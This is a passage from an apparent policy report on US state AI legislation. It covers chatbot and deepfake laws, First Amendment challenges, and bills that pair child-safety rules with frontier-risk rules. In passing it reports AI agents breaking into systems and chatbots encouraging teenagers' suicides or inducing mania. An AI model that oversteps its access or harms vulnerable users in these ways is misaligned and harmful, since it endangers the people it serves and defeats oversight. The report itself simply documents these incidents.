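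Economic conditions may matter too. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support consumer protection bills. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites a finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass such laws.

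These studies compare states, sponsors and bills, so they can't show whether an incident changed a bill's chances, but they do identify factors a study of incidents would have to control for. A chatbot bill that passes after a death may also have a well-placed sponsor, many co-sponsors and a governor from the right party.

### Did the stories cause the laws?

The best numerical evidence of an effect is the increase in bills introduced. Gluck and colleagues' figures imply about nine chatbot bills in 2025, the year the Raines sued. Early in 2026 their organisation was tracking 98 in 34 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), which links the proposals partly to "several high-profile incidents". The two counts may use somewhat different rules, but that probably can't explain a tenfold rise.

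A general enthusiasm for AI legislation does not easily explain the spread of companion chatbot laws. By Brennen's count, states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025. In 2025, only California and New York, both under Democratic control, had passed companion chatbot laws. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic-controlled states and eight Republican-controlled ones passed such laws or similar ones.

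President Trump's December 2025 order, which made an exception for child safety, is a more serious alternative explanation because it came between the two counts. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced what states chose to regulate, but that child safety would have attracted attention anyway. The lawsuits better explain why legislators chose chatbots in particular.

The share of chatbot bills that passed did not rise with the number introduced. About four of nine became law in 2025, compared with 14 of more than 100 in the first half of 2026. The 2025 sample is too small to prove that a bill's odds of passing got worse, but there is no sign that they improved. The stories probably led more legislators in more states to introduce bills, which produced more laws even though most of them failed.

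The case that harm stories produced laws faster is good for measures that extend an existing offence or interpret an old statute, but weak for laws that put substantial duties on AI companies. There is a moderate case that these stories influence which subjects legislators take up and when they act, but a much weaker one that they affect whether a particular bill passes. That seems to depend more on what the bill would cost and who opposes it.

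## Do laws written after an incident survive in court?

Federal judges have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, and an appeals court has suspended Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. Other laws remain in force because nobody has challenged them, or because judges rejected the challenges without deciding whether the laws violated free speech.

### The rules a judge applies

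The First Amendment protects most speech from government restriction, including most lies. Fraud and defamation are exceptions, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to add a general exception for false speech. A deepfake therefore doesn't lose protection just because it is fake.

A law is *content-based* if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on fake videos of candidates is content-based, unlike a limit on the volume of loudspeakers. Judges usually apply *strict scrutiny* to content-based laws. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

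A law is *overbroad* if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may forbid. A judge can strike down the whole law, even if the state could lawfully use it against some people. A law can also be too vague for people to know what it forbids. The rule against *compelled speech* limits the government's power to make people say things, including on labels, though the government has more freedom to require plain facts in advertising.

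Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. A platform can therefore defeat such a law without making a free speech argument.

Many of the rulings concern *preliminary injunctions*, which suspend a law while a case continues. The challenger has to show that waiting for a final ruling would cause irreparable harm, and judges expect anyone facing such harm to sue promptly. A state can win at this stage even if the law is later found unconstitutional.

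### California's two election laws

On 17 September 2024, Governor Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Christopher Kohls sued the same day. Kohls had made a parody campaign advertisement with a fake Kamala Harris voice, which Elon Musk shared that summer.

The first law, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" audio and video that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received such material could sue whoever posted or reposted it. Satire was legal only if it was labeled as manipulated.

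Judge John Mendez suspended California's AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down the following August. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the fake Biden call as an example of the danger. But he found that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to. It penalised fakes that might hurt a candidate but not those that might help one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. It also required only likely harm, whereas fraud and defamation usually require actual harm.

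The law required a label on satire so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because the same fake video could help a candidate with some voters and hurt them with others. When he asked whether the law covered the Harris parody, the state's lawyer took no position.

The judge's order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and two other plaintiffs, one of them the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Others could still face lawsuits under the law, though they could cite his reasoning in their defence.

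The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material. Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode it, so he didn't decide whether it violated the First Amendment. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and the video site Rumble. But in a *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), the state agreed not to enforce the law against any online platform unless an appeals court throws out the judgment.

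California appealed in September 2025, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by HLLI, the legal group that represents Kohls. The state argues that Section 230 doesn't stop it from requiring platforms to remove certain material, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*. The platforms replied in March 2026.

### Minnesota and Hawaii

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's 2023 law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election, or before a party's nominating convention, intending to harm a candidate or influence the result. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to suspend it. She found that Kohls lacked *standing*, the right to sue that comes from being at real risk of harm, because the law didn't seem to cover his labelled parodies. She also disregarded a statement about the dangers of deepfakes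 from an expert for the state, because it cited articles that an AI system had invented.

The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld her decision on 9 February 2026. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

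X brought its own case against the Minnesota law. According to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025), Judge Provinzino put X's constitutional claims on hold while Kohls appealed but allowed its Section 230 claim to continue. She rejected that claim in December 2025. FindLaw explains that the law targeted people who spread deepfakes, and X hadn't shown that it was likely to be prosecuted. She did not decide the First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. A law that mainly targets users is thus harder for a platform to challenge than one like AB 2655, which imposed duties on platforms.

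Hawaii's Act 191, from 2024, fared worse in court. From February of each election year until the November general election, it banned recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Labeled material was legal, but a video's label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the Hawaii law on 30 January 2026 and permanently barred the state from enforcing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of her ruling. Like Mendez, she accepted that the state had a compelling interest but thought the state could protect elections in less restrictive ways, such as fact-checking and teaching people to recognise deepfakes. The state's own expert agreed that teaching would help but said it would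 cost more than a ban. Park replied that the First Amendment doesn't let a state sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also thought the law left too much to officials' opinions about what might change a vote.

In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomes the decision as a victory for satire. He writes that one plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, planned to post AI-generated pictures of Hawaii's governor holding a sign that reads "Satire and parody require labels".

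### Why sexual deepfake laws are easier to defend

A law against fake nudes restricts speech that contributes little to public debate and injures a particular person. A law professor interviewed on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota's nudification ban had a stronger case than California's election law for this reason. State courts had upheld several earlier laws on sharing real intimate images. In 2020 Minnesota's highest court found that the state's law on sharing such images satisfied strict scrutiny.

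The comparison with real images is imperfect because a fake image, unlike a real photograph, doesn't reveal anything private. Mei argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) that none of the established exceptions to the First Amendment fits AI-generated pornography of real people well, so existing doctrine largely protects it. Courts could still uphold a narrow law under strict scrutiny, as Minnesota's did. Laws covering images of children are more likely to survive. When the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly computer-generated child pornography in 2002, it observed that altered pictures of real children affect those children's interests.

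Another advantage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act over state laws is that Section 230 doesn't stop Congress from adding duties for platforms, so the argument that defeated AB 2655 wouldn't work against the federal removal duty. A First Amendment challenge would be more serious, and the removal duty is probably the most vulnerable part because it lacks the exceptions that apply to the Act's criminal provisions.

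Minnesota's nudification ban is the main test so far of a law against the tools themselves. Minnesota enacted it on 7 May 2026, and xAI sued on 27 July, five days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it on 31 July and again on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as doubting that a company truly afraid of irreparable harm would have waited so long. He also stressed the "undisputed harm" that nudification causes. But he didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). By then, xAI had changed how Grok worked in Minnesota.

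On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the ban while xAI appeals. Eight months earlier it had refused to do the same for Franson, but Franson had waited 16 months and xAI less than three. According to Bot Mutiny, the order suspending the ban was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence of how the court will rule on the constitutional question.

Some of xAI's objections concern drafting. It argues that the ban covers images of people who consented, including images people make of themselves (MTSU). It also says the definition of an "intimate part" would cover a man's bare chest, and cites an AI-generated picture that President Trump posted of himself and cabinet members in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool (News From The States). The legislature could answer both objections with a short amendment, and the European Union's ban already makes an exception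 for consent.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled on Character.AI's request to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words and its users' right to receive them. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but said she wasn't ready to treat the output as speech at that stage. She thought the company hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She also let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, where her claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed.

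Conway's decision was preliminary and doesn't bind other judges, and the January 2026 settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. Another judge might decide that a chatbot's developers express themselves through the way they train it, or might protect its output because people want to read it.

Section 230 is probably less useful to chatbot companies than to social media platforms, because it covers material that somebody else provides and a chatbot writes its own replies. Its sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it shouldn't protect generative AI.

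States can also avoid a legal fight over a new chatbot law by suing companies under older laws. Early in 2026, Kentucky's attorney general became the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

### What the social media cases suggest

No legal challenge to a companion chatbot statute seems to have drawn wide attention by early December 2026. The closest precedents come from suits by NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, against laws on children's use of social media. They suggest that some parts of the chatbot laws are much more likely to survive in court than others.

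Some disclosure rules are easier to challenge than others. In 2025 a federal judge suspended Colorado's rule that platforms show warnings to minors, and the state appealed. NetChoice (2026) relied on that decision when it challenged a similar law in Minnesota, and in November it sued over New York's mental-health warnings (Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). Companies object to these warnings because they dispute that their products damage mental health. A notice that a chatbot is AI is harder to object to because nobody disputes that fact.

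Whether a design rule survives in court depends on its details. California tried to make platforms hide the number of "likes" on posts from minors. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated this as a content-based rule and found that the state had less restrictive ways to protect children's mental health. A time limit on chatbot use may be easier to defend than a ban on flattery or expressions of romantic interest, because the limit applies regardless of what the chatbot says.

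The same court has ruled twice on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a broad children's online privacy law. In 2024 it upheld an order suspending the requirement to assess risks to children in writing, but sent most of the case back to the trial judge, who again suspended the entire law (DLA Piper (2026)). In March 2026 the appeals court allowed more of the law to take effect. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice hadn't justified completely blocking the rule on estimating users' ages, but the limits on using children's data and on manipulative design were probably too vague. New York's 2026 chatbot law could be challenged as vague for its limits on emotional design.

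EPIC considers such defeats repairable, pointing out that Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina have passed newer versions of the design code without the vague terms. But redrafting doesn't always work. After NetChoice defeated an Arkansas social media law in March 2025, the state passed two replacements. By the end of the year a judge had suspended one, and NetChoice later asked a court to block the other.

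Age-check laws are more likely to survive in court than they used to be. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify age, using a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. A year later the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick complains that the opinion opens with pages of horror stories about social media and ignores evidence that its effects are more complicated. If he is right about the stories' influence, harm stories can help a law in court as well as in the legislature.

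### Did haste cause the defeats?

The four election laws differ in whom they bind and what the state must prove.

| Law | Whom it binds | Harm or intent required | Satire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (2024) | People who distribute deepfakes | Likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in an election | Legal only with a label | Struck down; order covers three plaintiffs |
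| California AB 2655 (2024) | Large platforms | Likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in an election | Exempt | Struck down under Section 230 |
| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | People who distribute deepfakes | Reckless disregard of a risk to a candidate or to voting | Legal only with a label | Struck down |
| Minnesota (2023) | People who share deepfakes | Intent to harm a candidate or influence an election | No separate exception | In force; free-speech question undecided |

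Haste doesn't explain the results well. Legislators introduced the two California bills in February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call, and had about seven months to improve them. They also had a narrower model in the state's 2019 law on election deepfakes, which exempted satire without requiring a label. Minnesota passed its law before the call, but that law is also fairly broad. Satirists usually intend to influence an election, so the Minnesota law could also fail if a judge reaches the free-speech question.

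The legislatures left thin records. Park noted that nothing in the history of Hawaii's law showed whether legislators had considered less restrictive options, and Mendez made a similar criticism of California. More hearings might have produced a fuller record, but Section 230 would still have blocked AB 2655.

A better explanation is that the laws restricted much more than the kind of speech involved in the incident. Kramer's message misled people about how voting worked. Mendez suggested that California could instead ban demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually interferes with voters. A law that narrow would probably cover a call like Kramer's but not the Harris parody. Hawaii already banned some false statements about voting procedures before it passed Act 191.

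To survive strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The fraudulent Biden call helped California prove a compelling interest, but it couldn't help show narrow tailoring, because one such call doesn't justify requiring comedians to label their jokes.

### Is the doctrine out of date?

Mei partly blames the courts. Mei argues that since the 1970s, the Supreme Court has cared less about whether information circulates freely and more about whether publishers and platforms control what they carry. This lets companies describe almost any duty to remove, label or explain material as interference with their editorial judgment. Mei warns that the First Amendment is becoming a "generalized veto on governance itself" and wants courts to rebuild the doctrine around democratic participation.

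The election rulings are most doubtful where they rely on *counter speech*, the idea that the remedy for false speech is more speech. Calvert traces this idea to a 1927 Supreme Court opinion, which recommended discussion as the remedy "if there be time". Kramer's calls went out two days before the vote. A convincing fake on the night before an election might leave no time to correct it. Experts for both California and Hawaii testified that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up.

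This argument supports a ban in the last few days of a campaign better than it supports Hawaii's, which lasted about nine months. The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii observed that written lies can also be convincing and spread quickly, and a state generally can't ban those. Mendez relied partly on evidence that people were already using X's crowd-sourced notes and Grok to check false claims. That evidence looks weaker after Grok produced the fake nudes of early 2026, though a tool that fails to refuse such requests can still be useful for checking claims.

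### Could frontier laws fail too?

Frontier laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, so the main free-speech risk is compelled speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. Mendez cited that decision for the rule that even a pure transparency measure faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. Also in 2024, the Ninth Circuit objected to the design code's risk assessments, and other laws that make companies give opinions about danger could face the same objection.

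Unlike those laws, SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not which lawful opinions people may read. Developers also write their own safety frameworks, so the state doesn't dictate what they say. Governments have long required companies to report drug side effects and toxic spills, and requiring AI developers to report critical safety incidents seems fairly similar. But a company could argue that its assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion on a disputed subject. xAI has made a compelled-speech argument against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

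It is harder to say whether a law that lets the government block a model's release would survive in court. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer that publishes its models openly might claim the same protection, although nobody reads a model's billions of numerical settings the way a programmer reads code.

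If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the lack of a past catastrophe could weaken the state's case. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state hadn't shown that the games caused harm. Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, but a judge could still ask for evidence that frontier models create the danger and that published frameworks reduce it. A state's lawyers could cite the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents as well as forecasts.

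## Can child-safety bills carry frontier-risk rules with them?

In early 2026, legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills that combined frontier and child-safety duties. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* described them as building on the frontier laws of California and New York. None of the four passed in combined form. Illinois enacted frontier rules on their own, and Tennessee's House passed separate child-safety rules that died in the Senate.

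### Why put them together?

A sponsor who adds child-safety provisions to a frontier-risk bill can call bereaved parents as witnesses, and gives colleagues who care little about catastrophic risk a reason to vote for the whole bill.

Sometimes one story supports both the child-safety and the frontier-risk parts of a bill. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee who sponsored Utah's bill, told the state House about a teenager named Adam, evidently Adam Raine. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* quotes him as saying that the company had rushed its chatbot out to beat a competitor and ignored its own safety protocols. No court has ruled on those allegations. But if they are true, a law that makes developers publish a safety plan and follow it would be a sensible response to Adam's death and to the risk of an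 AI-assisted biological weapon.

Bundling child-safety and frontier-risk rules gives anyone who dislikes one half a reason to oppose the whole bill. But after December 2025, sponsors had another reason to take that risk, because the White House had said it would spare state child-safety laws from preemption.

### How Washington came to exempt child safety

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a milder version of this moratorium with Ted Cruz. It would have lasted five years and exempted child-safety laws, among others, but only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies would use that condition against the exempted laws. Blackburn gave up on the deal, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium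 by 99 votes to 1.

That count exaggerates how many senators wanted state AI laws, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was certain to lose. The failed negotiation is more informative than the vote because it suggests that some Republicans wouldn't accept preemption without a firm exception for children.

Section 8(b) of President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 lists the kinds of state law that the administration's proposals to Congress shouldn't preempt, including child-safety protections, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter, *White House AI Policy Update*. Mintz points out that this doesn't exempt every state law that invokes children. The exception limits what the administration would ask Congress for, and doesn't rule out Justice Department lawsuits.

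In recommendations to Congress published in March 2026, the White House said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which it called inherently interstate. It would still let states protect children through "laws of general applicability", such as those on sexual exploitation and consumer fraud. The trade group NetChoice quoted these passages to Tennessee senators in its *Testimony in Opposition to the Tennessee General Assembly SJC on SB 2171* (2026). It argued that safety rules written specifically for chatbot companies aren't general laws, so even the child-safety half of the state's bundled bill fell outside the exception.

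Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supports the bundled bills, disagreed. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports that he told a Tennessee advisory council the bill qualified because it dealt with child safety and transparency and didn't prescribe how companies build models. NetChoice's reading fits the March wording better, while Doris's fits the looser December wording.

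Child-safety provisions could help a frontier rule pass a state legislature, but even on Doris's reading, the exception would give the rule little protection once the bundled bill became law. Congress can preempt the frontier provisions of a state law and leave the rest in place, roughly as the FRONTIER Act would.

### A common template

The four bills share so much wording that they almost certainly have a common source. The frontier-risk half of each bill comes largely from California's SB 53, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue and the definition of catastrophic risk.

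The child-safety half applies California's method to a different harm. It defines a "child safety risk" as a foreseeable risk that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. A chatbot is covered if minors are likely to use it and it has at least a million monthly users. The company must write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing the risk. It must also summarise its assessments before it adds a new model to the chatbot, and report incidents to the state within 15 days.

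The bills let companies choose their own safeguards. They don't require a helpline number, a time limit or a reminder that the chatbot is AI, which most chatbot laws require. Doris defended this approach at a Nebraska hearing described in Unicameral Update's *AI safety regulations considered*. He said most legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI, so they should let developers set their own standards and then hold them to their promises. This argument is reasonable for frontier models, where the best precautions are still uncertain, but less convincing for protecting suicidal teenagers, because legislators don't need technical expertise to understand a crisis helpline.

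The bills differ in which companies they cover. Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), applies its child-safety duties only to large frontier developers that run a chatbot. The Nebraska, Illinois and original Tennessee bills apply theirs to any company with a covered chatbot and $25 million in annual revenue. Utah's bill would probably not have covered a smaller company such as Character.AI, whose chatbot Sewell Setzer used.

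The findings at the start of the bills also differ. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) cites both a warning and actual harm, noting that industry experts have warned of "grave and catastrophic risks" and that "recent events" have shown serious risks to minors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261) has 13 findings, which mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control but never children. One repeats California's concession that models behind the frontier may also become dangerous. The findings suggest that the bill began as a text about catastrophe and gained child safety later.

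It isn't clear who that was. The Secure AI Project is a plausible candidate, because it was one of the outside sponsors of SB 53 and Doris promoted the bundled bills in Nebraska and Tennessee. But that doesn't prove he or his colleagues wrote them, and the bills name only the legislators who introduced them.

### Utah's bill and the White House memo

HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish separate plans for public safety and child protection, and to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers, and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

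Deseret News reported that stories like Jacob Irwin's had inspired the bill. Irwin, who has autism, had used ChatGPT at work for years when, around his thirtieth birthday, long conversations with it drew him into what doctors diagnosed as mania. He needed 60 days to recover and has sued OpenAI. Irwin praised the bill, but neither half directly addressed his case, because he was too old for the child-safety rules and one man's illness is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

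White House officials spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop HB 286 and offered no changes that would make it acceptable, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*. On 12 February they put their opposition in writing. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gives no legal argument and doesn't mention children. Within days Utah's House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote.

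The memo may not have been the only cause. House leaders had cancelled a floor vote earlier that month because of unresolved questions, though White House officials may have been pressing Fiefia by then. Utah's reputation mattered too. The state had courted AI companies for years with a policy office that offered them some protection from liability, and a fellow at the Libertas Institute, a libertarian group, told Deseret News he was surprised to see such a bill there.

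Utah's leaders distinguished between the child-safety and frontier-risk halves of HB 286. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, said the better place to protect children was in the products people use, not in the underlying technology. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he would move forward "for sure" with Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, which covered only chatbots. Even Mike McKell, HB 286's Senate sponsor, said legislators would still work on AI and child safety if they had to walk away from the bill. These remarks suggest that the frontier half was the problem. But all three men had already heard the White House's objection, so they may have been looking for a position the administration would tolerate.

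Voters don't seem to distinguish between child safety and frontier risk. In a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which favours regulation, more than 70% of Utah voters wanted major financial penalties for AI companies whose products persuade a teenager to commit suicide. As many wanted them for companies whose products give terrorists bomb-making instructions or interfere with the power grid.

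### Tennessee drops the frontier half

Representative Jason Zachary and Senator Ken Yager, both Republicans, sponsored Tennessee's bill. It originally combined a public safety plan for frontier developers with a child safety plan for chatbot companies. Doris told the advisory council on 14 April that the White House had reviewed the bill and that its sponsors had used the feedback. StateScoop couldn't establish which changes came from the administration.

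A more specific but less reliable account comes from Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a Senate committee meeting in early April. According to the summary, Yager told colleagues that the White House had suggested narrowing the bill's scope, and the committee then voted 6 to 3 to approve a version limited to child safety.

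On 16 April the Tennessee House voted 92 to 1 for an amendment that replaced the bill's entire text, then passed the bill 94 to 0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The amendment removed every duty concerning catastrophic risk but kept the child safety plan, the published assessments and the incident reports, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, according to the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026).

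The narrower bill still failed. The day before the House vote, the Senate had sent its own version back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. The House bill reached the Senate on 20 April and got no further than a first reading. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on 24 April. Its list of amendments shows that senators had the child-safety text from 10 April, so they had time to pass it.

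The senators' reasons aren't on record, but NetChoice had objected to both the child-safety and frontier halves of the bill. Although only the attorney general could enforce the bill, NetChoice predicted that bereaved families would use a company's published plan against it in ordinary negligence suits. If a company describes how it prevents self-harm and a child then dies, the family's lawyer can use the plan as evidence of what the company knew and promised. NetChoice is probably right. The possibility of such suits is also a large part of what would make the plans worth having, because a company can safely ignore promises that nobody can use against it.

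Tennessee legislators enacted a separate law on AI and mental health that year, so they weren't opposed to every rule on chatbots. They rejected a particular way of regulating chatbots, even with the frontier half removed.

### Nebraska hears no opposition

Nebraska's LB 1083 offers the clearest evidence that a sponsor considered the child-safety exception. Senator Tanya Storer told a committee on 9 February that her bill complied with the president's order because the order let states limit AI where minors were concerned. She also cited teenagers who had taken their own lives after chatbots encouraged them. A representative of the state attorney general supported the bill, saying the state couldn't ignore such stories, and nobody testified against it.

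LB 1083 still didn't become law, although Nebraska did enact a chatbot law in 2026. At the same hearing the committee had considered LB 1185, a bill solely about chatbots. It required disclosures, a crisis protocol, and measures against sexual content and emotional dependence. It also had support from the technology industry, which Storer's bill apparently lacked. The director of Tech Nebraska, a trade association, called it a workable balance, partly because it didn't let individuals sue.

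No evidence shows that the administration intervened in Nebraska, though the White House sent its Utah memo three days after this hearing and Nebraska's legislators may well have noticed. Many unopposed bills run out of time in short sessions. LB 1083 may have failed simply because a chatbot bill gave senators a less complicated way to respond to the same deaths.

### Illinois separates the two

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, sponsored Illinois's bundled bill, SB 3261. It was the strictest of the four because it would have barred large developers from using or releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. She filed a second bill the same day, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which contained only frontier rules, so she had an alternative from the start.

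After months of negotiation, she supported a third bill, SB 315, which took the title of her frontier-only bill. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that she attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks, but does not say whose red lines they were. Anthropic had supported the House version of the bundle, HB 4705, so at least one frontier developer was willing to accept both halves. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315.

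The Senate put its rules on AI companions in a separate bill, SB 316. It required companies to tell users that they were talking to AI, respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and take reasonable measures to keep harmful material from minors. These requirements differed from the child-safety plans in the bundled bill.

The frontier bill then advanced further than the companion bill, despite the popularity of child safety. On 21 May the Senate passed both, the companion bill unanimously and the frontier bill with five votes against. Six days later the House passed the frontier bill unanimously, but the companion bill was still in a House committee at the end of June, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Illinois End of Session Report* (2026).

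Illinois legislators were still interested in protecting children. In the same session, both chambers unanimously approved a bill requiring age checks and protective default settings online. The companion bill, SB 316, more likely ran into trouble over its enforcement provisions. NetChoice complained in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 316* (2026) that prosecutors across the state and private individuals could all bring cases, and that companies would face unlimited liability for behaviour they couldn't foresee. SB 315, the frontier bill, had support from the largest companies it covered. It was easier to pass, apparently because its sponsors had settled with the industry and SB 316's sponsors had not.

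### What survived

This table shows what happened to each half.

| State | Bundled bill | Frontier half | Child-safety half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286: set aside in the House | Not enacted | Not enacted; leaders preferred a chatbot bill |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 and SB 2171: rewritten before the House vote | Removed | Passed the House 94 to 0, died in the Senate |
| Nebraska | LB 1083: a hearing, no law | Not enacted | Not enacted; a separate chatbot law passed |
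| Illinois | SB 3261 and HB 4705: replaced by separate bills | Rewritten as SB 315, now law | Different companion rules in SB 316, still in a House committee in late June |

No state enacted the template's child-safety plan in any form. Where chatbot rules advanced, legislators had returned to specific requirements such as notices and crisis protocols. The template's frontier-risk rules became law in only one state, where their sponsor stopped relying on child safety to get them passed.

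### Did bundling help or hurt?

Bundling seems to have attracted Republican sponsors. Both frontier laws of 2025 came from Democratic-controlled states, whereas Republicans sponsored three of the four bundled bills. LegiScan lists 15 Republican sponsors and one Democrat for the Tennessee bill. The Utah and Tennessee bills passed their House committees without a vote against them. But child-safety provisions may not have been necessary to interest Republicans. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill containing only frontier rules in 2025.

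Tennessee provides the best evidence that the frontier-risk rules drew the opposition, because legislators there removed those rules and kept the child-safety ones. Cullimore's remarks in Utah and the White House's March framework also support this explanation. However, the Tennessee bill failed even without its frontier-risk rules, and in Illinois it was the child-safety rules that stalled. The Utah memo condemned the whole bill without specifying which part was at fault.

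Party control explains most of the apparent conflict in this evidence. In Republican states, a sponsor might need child-safety provisions to win votes for frontier rules, but legislators there also had the most reason to listen when a Republican White House objected. In Illinois, the White House had little influence over the Democratic majority, and sponsors didn't need child-safety provisions to win support for the frontier bill. Bundling was therefore most useful for attracting votes in Republican states, but it was also least able to protect frontier rules from White House objections there.

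The failure of all four bills is only weak evidence that bundling child safety with frontier-risk rules reduces a bill's chances. The bills came from one template, in one year, under one administration, so their outcomes weren't independent. States enacted about 12% of the AI bills introduced in 2025, and if each of the four had independently had that chance of passing, all four would have failed about 60% of the time. Even at the 23% success rate of deepfake bills, all four would have failed about 35% of the time. The failures do rule out the idea that adding child safety makes a frontier bill almost certain to pass.

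Other combined measures have passed. Connecticut's legislature approved SB 5, which combines a ban on AI companions for minors, disclosure rules for automated decisions, and a requirement that frontier developers let employees report dangers anonymously. IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* describes it as a compromise after three years of debate and an earlier veto threat. Its frontier requirement is much lighter than those in the four bundled bills, which probably made it easier to include. The European Union's ban on nudification tools also passed as part of a larger package, but that package had a deadline and gave companies a delay they wanted. The four American bills offered their opponents no comparable concession.

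A better test would compare a bundled bill with a frontier-only bill in the same legislature. Illinois comes closest, since Edly-Allen filed both kinds of bill there on the same day, and the frontier-only approach won. No Republican-controlled state has yet provided such a comparison.

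## Do harm-specific laws lead to frontier regulation or take its place?

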